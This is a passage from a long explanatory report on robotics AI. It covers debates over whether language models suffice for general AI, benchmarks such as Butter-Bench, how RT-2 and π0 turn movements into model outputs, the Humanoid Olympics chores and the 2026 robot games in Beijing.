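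Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, is closer to the companies' view. He thinks language models are a good starting point but lack several things an employee has, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. In October 2025 he estimated that fixing this would take about a decade. He was also unimpressed with coding agents then, but within a few months he was using them for most of his programming. This suggests that even a moderate sceptic who works with the technology every day can underestimate how fast it is improving.

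### Those who expect present methods to be enough

Some leaders of AI companies think they can reach general AI by extending their current methods. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that it could come as early as 2026 (later quoted in Digital Journal). These leaders' main reason is that models have improved fairly steadily as developers have added computing, data and reinforcement learning, and that developers have repeatedly added abilities critics said language models lacked, such as multi-step reasoning, without starting again from a different design.

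Defenders of language models also argue that if general AI does require a new idea, the models may help researchers find it, since they are already speeding up AI research. METR's finding that models did badly when asked to design new tests of AI weakens this argument, because inventing a new kind of AI would require even more of the same judgement.

Both sides have money at stake. Digital Journal points out that predictions that general AI will arrive soon help justify hundreds of billions of dollars in computing spending, and LeCun has raised a billion dollars by arguing the opposite. Louis Castricato, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, has also turned from language models to AI for the physical world. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) reports that he began to feel he had reached a dead end in his eighth year of studying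 language models.

### A survey of 475 researchers

People often cite the AAAI report as evidence that most researchers agree with LeCun. In its survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general AI.

The question doesn't mention language models. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, makes that link, but "current AI approaches" could also include JEPA, which LeCun had proposed three years earlier. It is also unclear what counts as scaling up. A researcher who expected bigger models to fail, but thought a few improvements to their training would be enough, could honestly have answered "unlikely" while being much closer to Amodei than to LeCun.

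The 475 respondents were also not a random sample of AI researchers. About 20% were students, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and only 19% worked in corporate research, though companies build most of the leading models. Just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI, so the 76% figure may be based on far fewer than 475 answers.

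Other answers suggest that many respondents wanted a mixture of methods. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, a view close to Marcus's. Among those who answered the questions on embodied AI, 75% agreed that having a body was important for the future of AI research.

The survey is good evidence that academic researchers were sceptical in early 2025. But it came before AI systems reached gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad or solved the games in ARC-AGI-3, and some respondents would probably answer differently now.

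### Evidence that would settle it

A fair test of LeCun's view would be to train a world model and a robot model built on a language model with the same robot recordings and the same amount of computing. Both would then have to do long tasks with unfamiliar objects, without being given pictures of the intermediate steps. Robot recordings are scarce, so a model that learned a new chore from ten hours of them would have a large advantage over one that needed a thousand. If world models showed no such advantage, the case for them would be much weaker.

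Researchers could test Sutton's view by putting a model to work in the same office for six months and checking whether it made fewer mistakes by the end, without anyone retraining it or rewriting its instructions. They could test Marcus's view by changing the rules of a familiar task and checking whether the model followed the new ones every time.

A clear winner may never emerge, because researchers are already combining the approaches. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model to answer questions about videos, and the combined system achieved the best results for its size on several tests. They also suggest using language models to let people give a robot its goals in words instead of pictures. Language model companies also train on images and video, and use reinforcement learning much as Sutton recommends.

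If the first good household robot uses a language model to understand requests and a world model to plan its movements, LeCun could say that the language model alone was not enough, and Anthropic or Google could say that they had succeeded by extending one. To make a testable prediction about this, both sides would have to agree beforehand on how much a language model can change and still count as one.

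## RT-2 and the language models retrained to move robots

A developer can put a language model in a robot without changing the model. The model picks commands such as "drive forward half a metre", and ordinary software turns the wheels. A developer can also retrain the model as a vision-language-action model, which outputs the movements itself. Google DeepMind and the robot maker Figure each use both kinds in the same robot, with one model planning the task and another moving the body.

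### Passing the butter

Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI models do practical jobs, tried the first approach in October 2025 in *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025). The company gave six models control of a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray. The robot had no arms, so the models never had to control a joint. They could tell it to drive a certain distance, turn, go to a point on its map, take a photo, send a message, wait or return to its charger.

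Each model attempted each of six tasks five times. Three people did the same tasks by remote control, using the same commands, without having seen the tasks or the building's layout beforehand.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the parcels near the exit | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which parcel contains butter | 40% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has left their desk | 0% | 0% | 100% |
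| Wait until someone has taken the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in legs of at most 4 metres | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Do a whole delivery within 15 minutes | 40% | 27% | 100% |
| Overall | 40% | 27% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score, succeeding in 12 of 30 attempts (40%). Claude Opus 4.1 came second with 11, so the order of the leading models means little. The difference between models and people is much too large to be due to chance.

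Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and left for its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken it. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly guessed which bag held the butter, but it turned the wrong way while trying to get a better view, lost its bearings and gave up. On the kitchen task, models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the kitchen, regardless of the walls. Claude succeeded in three of five runs, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck, because the robot sometimes drifted round the corner after enough failed attempts.

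In early testing, a model drove the robot down some stairs. It began to avoid stairs once the researchers told it that it had wheels, but it often could not tell stairs from a ramp. One model moved closer to take a warning photo, misjudged the distance and drove off the edge.

Gemini Robotics ER 1.5, the one model of the six that Google had trained to reason about physical tasks, succeeded in only 8 of its 30 attempts. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that this training did not help, but their comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro is weak. The difference of four successes could easily be chance. ER 1.5 also responds about as fast as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than Pro, so Google may have built it on Flash. In three of the full deliveries, ER 1.5 failed because it asked too many questions.

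Petersson concluded that "LLMs are not ready to be robots", DIGITIMES reported. That was a fair summary in 2025, but the models it was based on are now several generations old. Google has since worked on one of their weaknesses, detecting when a step is finished. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* gives Google's figures for the newer planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which identified the moment to stop or complete an action with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of about a second. It did less well at identifying which fifth of a task the robot had reached, with 57.4% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

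Even a perfect planner would not have made the robots of 2025 good at housework. Sharrock and colleagues point out that Figure planned its laundry and dishwasher demonstrations with a fairly small language model, with 7 billion weights. They take this as a sign that the software controlling the hands was limiting those robots.

### How RT-2 turned movements into tokens

Google also used to keep planning and movement separate. In March 2023 it announced PaLM-E, a language model that could take images as input and write commands such as "move the blue block to the left". A smaller model on the robot translated each command into movements.

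This arrangement wastes much of the large model's knowledge. The large model can output an instruction to put a can next to a photo of Taylor Swift, but the instruction is useless if the smaller model can't recognize her. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the team behind Google's next system, RT-2, planned to delete the smaller model and train PaLM-E to control the robot directly. RT-2 came out in July 2023.

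Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. The model receives a picture from the robot's camera and a question, such as "What action should the robot take to pick up the can?"
2. It answers with eight whole numbers. One says whether the task is finished, three say how far to move the gripper along each axis, three say how far to rotate it, and the last says how far to open it.
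3. Software converts the numbers into a movement, and the arm carries it out.
4. The camera takes a new picture, and the model gets the same question again. A simple task can take dozens of rounds.

A language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens, so it cannot put out just any distance. The team therefore cut the range of each kind of movement into 256 equal bins and gave each bin a number. Suppose one command can move the gripper up to 10 cm either way along an axis, a range of 20 cm:

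200 mm / 256 ≈ 0.8 mm

Bin 128 then means almost no movement, bin 91 means about 29 mm in one direction, and bin 241 means about 89 mm in the opposite direction. Rounding to the nearest bin shifts the gripper by at most 0.4 mm, which hardly matters when picking up a can.

The team made two versions of RT-2, one from PaLI-X and one from PaLM-E. PaLI-X already had a separate token for every whole number up to 1,000, so the team used those tokens for the bins. PaLM-E had no such tokens, so the team reassigned its 256 least-used tokens to the bins. When the model controlled the robot, the software blocked every token that did not stand for a movement, because the arm could not carry out ordinary words.

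This trick let the team train the model to predict the next token of a movement, the same way others had trained it on text, without changing the network's architecture.

### Learning from the web and from kitchens

Google collected the robot data by having people operate 13 robots remotely in kitchens for 17 months. The robots picked up objects, opened drawers and put things away more than 130,000 times, and each recording came with a short description of the task.

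Brohan and colleagues trained RT-2 on a mix of these recordings and the web material that the original models had learned from, such as captions and questions about pictures. They counted the robot recordings more heavily so that the web material would not dominate. A model fine-tuned only on robot data coped less well with new situations. They think the mixture kept the model from forgetting what it had already learned. A version with 5 billion weights and no earlier training on text and images did very poorly, so they didn't try a larger one without that training.

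The best-known demonstration used a can of Coca-Cola and framed photos of Snoop Dogg, Tom Cruise and Taylor Swift. When asked to "move coke can to Taylor Swift", the robot moved the can to her photo, even though none of the robot recordings included her. Karol Hausman, a member of the team, told Understanding AI that this was when he realised that knowledge from the internet could guide a robot's movements.

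The team also ran about 6,000 trials. They compared RT-2 with RT-1, an earlier Google model with 35 million weights that had learned from the same robot recordings:

| Kind of task | RT-2 compared with RT-1 |
|---|---|
| Tasks from the robot recordings | About the same |
| New objects, backgrounds and places | About twice the success rate |
| Instructions that need knowledge from the web | More than three times the success rate (best version) |

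The new places included a kitchen sink and an office desk with monitors. Instructions in the last group included a request in Spanish and requests to move an apple to the cup of the same colour and to move an object near the sum of two plus one. For this group, the team tested the models one after another in identical conditions, so changes in lighting or object positions are unlikely to explain the difference.

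I find the first row the most informative. Even the smallest RT-2 had about 140 times as many weights as RT-1, yet it was no better at tasks that both had practised. It was much better at working out which object to move and where, but web training had given it no new movements. Brohan and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that robots might learn new skills from videos of people.

Later in the same interview, Hausman also criticized how the robot moved, calling the Coke demonstration "totally unimpressive". In another trial, the gripper picked up a strawberry and lurched back and forth for several seconds before just about getting it into the right bowl.

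### Fifty movements at a time

RT-2's movements were jerky largely because it was slow. It was too big to run on the robot, so it ran in a Google data centre and sent its commands over the network. A robot ideally gets about 50 commands a second, but the version with 5 billion weights sent about five, and the largest, with 55 billion, sent one to three.

Hausman left Google with four others from the RT-2 team and helped found Physical Intelligence. The company's first model, π0, appeared in October 2024. It keeps a vision-language model to interpret the scene and the request, but a separate part of the network, the action expert, computes the movements. The action expert produces up to 50 movements at once using flow matching, a method related to the way many image generators turn random noise into a picture.

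In training, the software takes a recorded movement and a random number, and mixes them:

mixture = (1 − t) × random number + t × recorded movement

Here t runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all movement). The network sees the mixture, the value of t, the camera images and the instruction, and has to predict the direction from the noise to the movement:

direction = recorded movement − random number

Say the recorded movement is 12 mm to the right and the random number is 8 mm to the left. The direction from the random number to the recorded movement is then 20 mm to the right. When the robot is working, the software has no recording, so it starts from a random number and uses the network to predict the direction. If it starts from 8 mm to the left again and takes ten small steps, and the network predicts perfectly, each step moves 2 mm to the right and the result is 12 mm to the right.

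The action expert does this for every number in the burst at once. If a robot needs eight numbers for each command, a burst of 50 commands takes 400 numbers. RT-2's method would have produced them one at a time, as 400 separate tokens, whereas flow matching refines them all together in a few passes. At 50 commands a second, the burst covers one second of movement.

The random start also helps the network avoid averaging different movements. If a jug is in the way, some people in the recordings may reach round the left of it and others round the right. A network trained to give one best guess would tend to average the two and hit the jug. With flow matching, some random starts lead to the left and others to the right. RT-2 could avoid the average too, because it picked one bin rather than blending several, so the main advantage of flow matching over RT-2 is speed.

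Developers still use tokens, which are convenient for training. In January 2025 Physical Intelligence announced a more compact way of writing movements as tokens, and said it made training five times faster. A few months later the company published a training method intended to preserve what a model learned from the web while still letting it produce movements quickly.

### Other robots, practice and memory

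Physical Intelligence's later models also tackle problems that faster output cannot solve:

| Date | Model or method | Main change, according to the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | π0 | Learns from many tasks and several kinds of robot |
| April 2025 | π0.5 | Cleans kitchens and bedrooms it has never been in |
| November 2025 | π*0.6 | Improves through reinforcement learning on real tasks |
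| March 2026 | MEM | Remembers earlier events, for tasks longer than ten minutes |
| April 2026 | π0.7 | Combines skills to do tasks missing from its training |

Training on several kinds of robot lets a company pool recordings that would otherwise each be useful for only one machine. This is harder than pooling text, because the same command can have different effects on a light arm and a heavy one. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a test with two heavy industrial arms, for which the company had no recordings of folding laundry. The model had learned to fold T-shirts on a much smaller robot. Although the larger robot had to move differently, the model folded shirts consistently and succeeded as often as expert human operators trying the task on those arms for the first time.

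That is impressive, since the operators had an average of 375 hours of experience controlling robots. But they were working an unfamiliar machine by remote control, and someone folding a shirt with their own hands would be a much tougher standard.

A robot that learns only from demonstrations copies its operators' slow pace and hesitations along with their skill, and reinforcement learning can correct this. With π*0.6, the robot practised making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and training that favoured fast, successful attempts produced specialist models. Physical Intelligence then trained π0.7 on the specialists' data and reports that this single model matched their success rates and was sometimes faster.

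Feeding in all that experience could have made the model worse, because many of the recordings show slow or clumsy attempts, so the company labelled them. If a robot takes three minutes to clear a table and drops a fork, the recording is labelled slow and low-quality. When the robot is put to work, it is asked for fast, high-quality behaviour. The model can therefore learn from the bad attempt how forks and tables behave without learning to drop forks. Its instructions can also include a picture, generated by a small world model, of how the next step should end. With V-JEPA 2, people had to supply such pictures.

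Memory matters because RT-2 chose each movement from the current picture alone. In a cooking task, it could not have determined whether it had already salted the soup, since salted and unsalted soup look the same.

π0.5's new kitchens and bedrooms are a harder test of generalisation than RT-2's sink and desk, where the robot mostly picked things up and put them down. They are still a long way from showing that someone could buy the robot and rely on it to clean any kitchen.

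### Light bulbs and air fryers

Google's newer robot systems use one model to plan and another to control movement. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents the planning model, which interprets video, uses other software and can coordinate several robots. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the movement model, released the same day, as controlling a robot "from feet to fingertips". Google's earlier models could control only the upper half of a humanoid for work at a table, while the new one can also make it walk and crouch, according to Infobae's *Gemini Robotics 2 permite el control inteligente de todo el cuerpo* (2026).

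Innovation Post lists Google's success rates, which vary a great deal:

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo humanoid, Inspire hands | Pick objects off a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick objects off a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick objects off the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo humanoid, Sharpa hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Close a bin bag | 44% |
| | Close a ziplock bag | 40% |
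| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo arms, two-fingered grippers | Insert parts precisely | 89.6% |
| | Sort different tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | Pick up and place objects | 74.2% |

The light bulb tasks show the difference between knowledge and skill. Any language model can explain how to screw a bulb in or out, at about equal length, but the physical tasks are very different. Removing a bulb mostly requires the robot to hold it and keep turning, while fitting one requires it to line up the thread, press gently and notice if the bulb has gone in crooked. The robot succeeded at fitting the bulb less than half as often as at removing it.

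The precise insertion result shows that robots can handle some contact well. A two-fingered gripper on a fixed arm is much easier to control than a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom, and inserting a part that always fits the same way depends less on touch. The low scores for bulbs and bags are therefore partly due to the hands being harder to control, and a better language model would not necessarily raise those scores.

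π0.7's attempt to cook a sweet potato shows what language can contribute. Physical Intelligence asked the robot to put one in an air fryer, a task for which it had collected no demonstrations. After a few false starts, the robot did part of the job but didn't finish. When a person talked it through the task one step at a time, it did much better. The company then used this coaching to train a planner to give the instructions itself, and the robot could do the task with no one operating or coaching it.

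The robot evidently had most of the movements it needed but could not put them in order from the single request. Instructions in words fixed that, without anyone guiding the arm by hand. This also explains why companies still use a separate planner, even though RT-2 was supposed to make a second model unnecessary.

It is hard to tell how new the task was, though. The company searched the training data and found two recordings of robots closing an air fryer, and related examples in a public dataset. It thinks the skill came from combining these with web data. If so, loading a sweet potato still took more than replaying a recording.

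Coaching doesn't help if the robot lacks the basic movements. When Physical Intelligence fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model on chores from the Humanoid Olympics, it completed none of them, while a model that had first trained on many other robot tasks succeeded 52% of the time. So names, goals and the order of steps carry over from language fairly well, but a robot has to learn force, contact and timing from physical data.

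### Who has tested the models

Nearly all of these results come from the developers. The main exception, Butter-Bench, deliberately left out movement models. Google ran the trials of RT-2 and Gemini Robotics, and Physical Intelligence chose the demonstrations of its own models. That company also has a strong financial reason to impress people. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reported in October that it was seeking at least $1 billion from investors.

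In November 2026, Google announced the newer model that sorted parts for Mercedes. Parada (2026) says in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that the model improves dexterity, reliability and safety, but this is also Google's own assessment.

Outsiders have few ways to compare the models. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that robotics has many benchmarks but few rankings that anyone keeps up to date. One simulated test, PolaRiS, predicts real performance well, but it covers only the models its creators chose for their paper. A researcher can compare two chatbots by sending both the same thousand questions in an afternoon, but comparing two robot models takes a robot, a room and someone to put the objects back after each attempt.

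Limited access to the best models is another obstacle. Physical Intelligence has released the weights of some older models, including π0.5, for anyone to download and study. Its best models were available only to partners until 13 October 2026. That day, Physical Intelligence and a rival, Generalist, opened waiting lists for customers who want to run the companies' models on their own robots. Google has had a similar list for more than a year, according to Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal*.

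*Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how Physical Intelligence's customers usually put its models to work. They record demonstrations of their task, fine-tune the model, try it on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to record next. Most of this would be unnecessary if the model could do any new job on request. But the process can be quick. Almond, which builds two-armed robots, needed four days of it before one of its robots could smooth the edges of metal spacers that go into the robot itself.

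The models mostly run in a data centre, as RT-2 did in 2023, so some early customers had trouble with their network connections. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* recommends a good deal of caution about the industry's demonstrations and describes robots' abilities so far as very limited. But its author can imagine those abilities improving very quickly, given how fast other kinds of AI have improved.

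## The Humanoid Olympics, a list of chores set as a challenge

Robot companies usually choose their own demonstrations, so it helps when an outsider names the tasks before anyone has tried them. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, which challenged robot makers to get their robots to do 15 everyday chores and promised a medal to the first robot to complete each. Holson used to work at Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, and has since joined OpenAI. He was disappointed by the first World Humanoid Robot Games, a sports event in Beijing in August 2025, and argued that people care much more about whether robots can do their chores.

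### Fifteen chores

Holson started from the method that was working best at the time, learning from hundreds of recordings of a person steering the robot through a job of 10 to 30 seconds. He thought this method had four weaknesses. The operator can't feel how hard the robot is pushing, and can do little with its fingers except open and close them. The robot's hands have no sense of touch. Judging from videos, he guessed that its movements were accurate only to within one to three centimetres. Folding a towel is possible despite all four, so he picked chores that seemed to require something more. Three of them show what he had in mind:

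- **Making a peanut butter sandwich.** The robot has to open the jar, pick up a knife and adjust its grip until it can scoop and spread without the knife twisting. It then has to close the jar and cut the sandwich in half.
- **Using a key.** Someone drops a keyring with at least two keys into the robot's hand. Without putting it down, the robot has to find the right key, line it up with the lock, push it in and turn it. This takes both precision and force.
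- **Pulling open a self-closing door and going through it.** The robot has to grip the handle hard, but if it pulls in slightly the wrong direction, its hand slips off. The door then starts to close while the robot is in the doorway. Holson had once programmed a robot to do this, but it took over four minutes and needed a special doorstop.

To win, a team had to submit an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working on its own. Holson had filmed himself doing the chores, and the robot could take up to ten times as long as he did.

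In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he recalled expecting robots to earn some of the bronze medals in the first month or two and the silver and gold ones over the next six months. He thought the hardest would take up to a year and a half. In his original post, he was more pessimistic about hanging up a man's dress shirt, which he thought was 3 to 10 years away. He also believed home robots were at least 15 years away.

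### Physical Intelligence's answer

IHMC Robotics won the first medal in October by getting a robot through a door with a round knob in 18 seconds. On 22 December Physical Intelligence announced that it had fine-tuned its latest model, based on π0.6, to complete the gold-medal chore in three of the five categories and the silver-medal chore in the other two. For most chores, the fine-tuning took less than nine hours of recordings.

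Here is how the list stood in January 2026:

| Category | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang up a dress shirt: unclaimed |
| Tools | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence (with two grippers) |
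| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog poop bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange: unclaimed |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off its own hand: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

Scientific American credits Physical Intelligence with 11 chores, whereas Understanding AI (2026) counts 10. The difference is probably peeling an orange, which the company did not count because its robot used a tool, which the rules forbid. The task with the key was also borderline. The robot picked the key up from a table and used both grippers to turn it round, and Holson left the one-handed version open for someone else.

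On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and made 72% progress. If a successful attempt counts as 100% progress, the failed ones got a little over 40% of the way:

(72 − 52) / 48 ≈ 0.42

Holson had expected several of the chores to require force sensors or many-fingered hands, but Physical Intelligence used neither. Its robots have simple grippers and wrist cameras that film the objects up close. When the knife presses on the bread, the camera records the blade shifting and the bread squashing, from which the model can estimate the force. "I was wrong on all those counts," Holson wrote, as quoted in the newsletter *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* (2026).

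This is some evidence against Brooks's view that robots need data on touch and force to become dexterous. Spreading peanut butter is still far from human dexterity, but a camera can evidently replace a sense of touch in more tasks than experts thought.

### The same chores without robot pre-training

For comparison, Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned a standard vision-language model that had learned from text and images but not from the company's large collection of robot recordings.

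| What the model had learned before the chores | Average success | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images, then many robot tasks | 52% | 72% |
| Text and images only | 0% | 9% |

The standard model could presumably have described a peanut butter sandwich and listed the steps for making one, but a few hours of demonstrations were not enough to enable it to carry them out. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to get a household robot by briefly tuning a good language model for each chore.

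The successful model also started as a language model, so the result doesn't show that language models are useless for robots. Holson has become more positive about them for this reason. He used to think they could only put the steps of a job in order, which is the easy part. Now he notes that a robot's model has already learned what a teapot is before anyone trains it to pour tea. The company did not report results for a model with robot training but no training on text and images, so the comparison can't show how much the earlier training contributed. Google's RT-2 team had tried a similar comparison, and the version without web training did very poorly.

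Physical Intelligence calls large-scale robot pre-training "essential", a stronger claim than the test supports. The standard model might have learned the chores from 100 hours of demonstrations each instead of nine, in which case pre-training would save a lot of work but not be strictly necessary. Some of the benefit of pre-training may also come from practice with similar arms and grippers, rather than from general knowledge of how objects behave. Testing the pre-trained model on an unfamiliar robot would help separate the two.

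The company's choice of language model also matters. Newer models may be a better starting point, as Claude Fable 5.2's RoboDojo score suggests, though simulated objects are usually much easier to handle than a real greasy pan.

The company that ran and scored both versions also sells the kind of model that won. The gap between 72% and 9% is too large for generous scoring to explain, but the 52% is less certain. It is also an average, so it doesn't show how much results varied between chores. Five chores at 95% and five at 9% would average 52%, and that robot would be far more useful than one that failed half the time at every chore.

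### Slow robots and many oranges

The robots took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the chores, according to Understanding AI, and they had to repeat failed attempts. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, a robot with a 52% success rate needs roughly 8 to 19 times as long as a person per completed chore. That may be acceptable for socks, which the robot can do while its owner is asleep or at work, but not for making a sandwich.

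Physical Intelligence acknowledges that the robots were often inconsistent and that it did not do everything it could to improve them. Reinforcement learning had already made its robots faster and more reliable at other tasks. In March 2026 the company announced a quicker form of reinforcement learning that improves precise movements with a few hours of data.

The amount of preparation is harder to dismiss. To teach the robot to turn a sock inside out, people steered it through 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data. Each example took nearly three minutes on average, so the job is slow even for a person controlling the robot's grippers. The team also peeled a lot of oranges in preparation.

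After all this, the robot could turn that kind of sock inside out in that kind of setting. Holson warns that it might fail with a different sock, table or lighting. He estimates that each step towards handling more variety takes about ten times as much data, so days of collecting become weeks or months. A family would not put up with eight hours of training for every new chore.

Two of the chores were physically impossible for the robot, even with better software or a skilled human operator. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it could not peel an orange without a tool. Holson had predicted trouble with the shirt partly because a strong, dexterous hand that fits in a sleeve is hard to build. That forecast has held up better than his forecasts for chores that only required the robot to learn more.

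The results still led him to expect home robots in six years at the earliest, instead of 15. That means about 2032, which had been the Metaculus forecasters' median for a reliable household robot. He moved the date because he had not expected robots to do useful things around the house so soon, even in a demonstration. He thinks making them reliable and safe will take most of the remaining time.

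### Claims from other teams in 2026

In April the Chinese company Xingdong Era claimed to have beaten Physical Intelligence at three of the chores. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reports that Xingdong Era's robot was 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's at peeling oranges, which it did without tools, 25% faster with the key and 30% faster with the sock. It also reports that the robot needed 32% fewer examples for the sock, or about 120 instead of 176 if both companies counted examples in the same way.

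Peeling an orange by hand would meet a condition that Physical Intelligence could not. The 25% improvement on the key task is exactly what Holson requires of a challenger. But these are the company's own figures, and speed is hard to judge without a success rate, since a robot may work faster but fail more often. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* suggests that the company won everything, but the claim covers only three of the 15 chores.

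Early in 2026 the American company Figure showed a humanoid working on its own for four minutes, carrying out 61 actions that combined walking with handling objects. Unlike Physical Intelligence's robots, it had touch sensors as well as cameras in its hands. If failures were independent and any one of them ended the attempt, the robot would need to succeed at almost 99% of the actions to finish the job even half the time.

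Two announcements in August addressed how much training a robot needs. Generalist said its newest model could do a new task after one human demonstration, and Skild AI claimed the same from a single video, for tasks of up to ten minutes. If outsiders confirm this for chores as awkward as the sock, the strongest objection to Physical Intelligence's result will no longer apply. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, says his company has basically solved new backgrounds but still finds new objects difficult. His example is a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip and is then given one with buckles.

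### Eggs, duvets and a yo-yo

In January 2026, Holson published 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, noting that robots had done nearly all of the first list a year and three months sooner than he expected. He also said he was less confident in his guesses than before.

Some of the new tasks require speed, which none of the old ones did. A robot has to catch an egg thrown from at least three feet away, hammer a nail until it is flush with the wood, and throw a yo-yo. Other tasks require strength and reach, like putting a fitted sheet on a bed, or cooperation, like carrying a coffee table through a door with a person. The robot also has to open a granola bar and turn to page 67 of a paperback while holding it. Putting on a duvet cover is the task Holson least wanted to do himself. A robot is allowed ten times as long as he took, or 46 minutes.

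Several readers of the first list complained that the robots only mimicked cleaning, so Holson added a task that requires them to sponge up a large ketchup spill without leaving any residue.

As of early September, Understanding AI knew of no team that had announced a solution to any of these tasks. Companies had completed most of the first list in well under the same length of time. This suggests that Holson found some real limits the second time, though companies might also have lost interest in his medals or be working on products instead. Holson wrongly assumed that the first list would take years, so it would be unwise to assume the same of the second.

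Even this list contains no long jobs. Frying an egg and taking out the rubbish are among its longest chores, and neither took Holson more than five minutes, whereas assembling a bed or painting a room can take hours. Théophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, thinks robot companies should concentrate on tasks of five to ten minutes and leave longer plans to the makers of general-purpose AI. Understanding AI doubts that the work divides so neatly, because people often change a plan when they discover something halfway through a job. Someone who finds a rotten board while painting a wall, for example, has to stop and fix it.

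### The fastest robot in Beijing

The World Humanoid Robot Games returned to Beijing in August 2026 with more than 2,000 robots. Boston 25 News' *2,000 humanoid robots take part in robot olympics* (2026) reports that a robot ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds on the opening day, faster than Usain Bolt's 9.58. Banyan Hill's *A Robot Just Outran the Fastest Human in History* gives the best time as 8.64 seconds, by the robot Tiangong Ultra, which took 21.50 seconds a year earlier.

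Cutting a time by 60% in a year is a remarkable feat of engineering, but it is very weak evidence that robots can do housework, mainly because a runner doesn't have to deal with objects that move or change shape. Brian Machado, head of the robot maker Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is simpler than most tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything". The same is true of a running track. Engineers can simulate a robot's legs on a flat surface well enough for the robot to practise in the simulation. Pillows, bags of crisps and glasses of water, which all behave differently when a robot picks them up, are much harder to simulate.

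A sprint also has one fixed goal, so engineers can design the whole machine around it. Many of the sprinters could not stop, so they ran into padded barriers and fell over. Some caught fire, and a photograph in OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026) shows officials putting out a burning robot after the 100-metre final. In April a humanoid had run a half marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, also faster than the human record, but it had a map of the course and a crew of handlers, according to Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026).

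Spectators can easily forget these conditions, because a person who can run that fast can also open a door. Brooks told Scientific American that seeing a robot do one thing well fools people into thinking it has a human's general competence.

Nearly half of the events at the Games were more practical. Robots sorted books, laid bricks, picked up beans with tweezers and plugged charging cables into electric cars. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reports that they struggled with tasks such as hammering nails, which is also on Holson's second list. Jonathan Roberts, a professor of robotics in Australia, thinks these events are the real test. In *Beyond Spectacle*, he describes robots having trouble with a cable at the wrong angle, an object slightly out of reach and a package that shifted. He thinks the hardest part is noticing that something has gone wrong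 and working out what to do next.

Just over 40% of the events at the Games required full autonomy. In the others, people could steer the robots or give them some instructions, so a successful performance may reflect the operator's skill as much as the robot's.

Work on athletic robots may still help make useful ones, since both need good motors and balance. Yu Chao, chief executive of Lumos Robotics, told SBS that the Games could improve hardware, but that running and jumping alone do not make anyone more efficient. The organisers are moving towards chores like those in Holson's challenge. According to Il Foglio's *Record-breaking humanoids* (2026), the 2027 Games will focus more on the home, with contests in cooking complex dishes and ironing clothes.

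## The estimate that robots are at least five years behind language models

At the World Robot Conference, also held in Beijing in August 2026, Zhang Jianzhong, who runs the Chinese chip maker Moore Threads, said that the models controlling robots were "at least five years behind" those for language. Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026) credits several experts with this view, but Zhang is the only one it quotes giving the figure. The article also says that experts think large-scale use of robots could be three to eight years away, depending on the application, which would mean between 2029 and 2034.

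### Counting weights and chips

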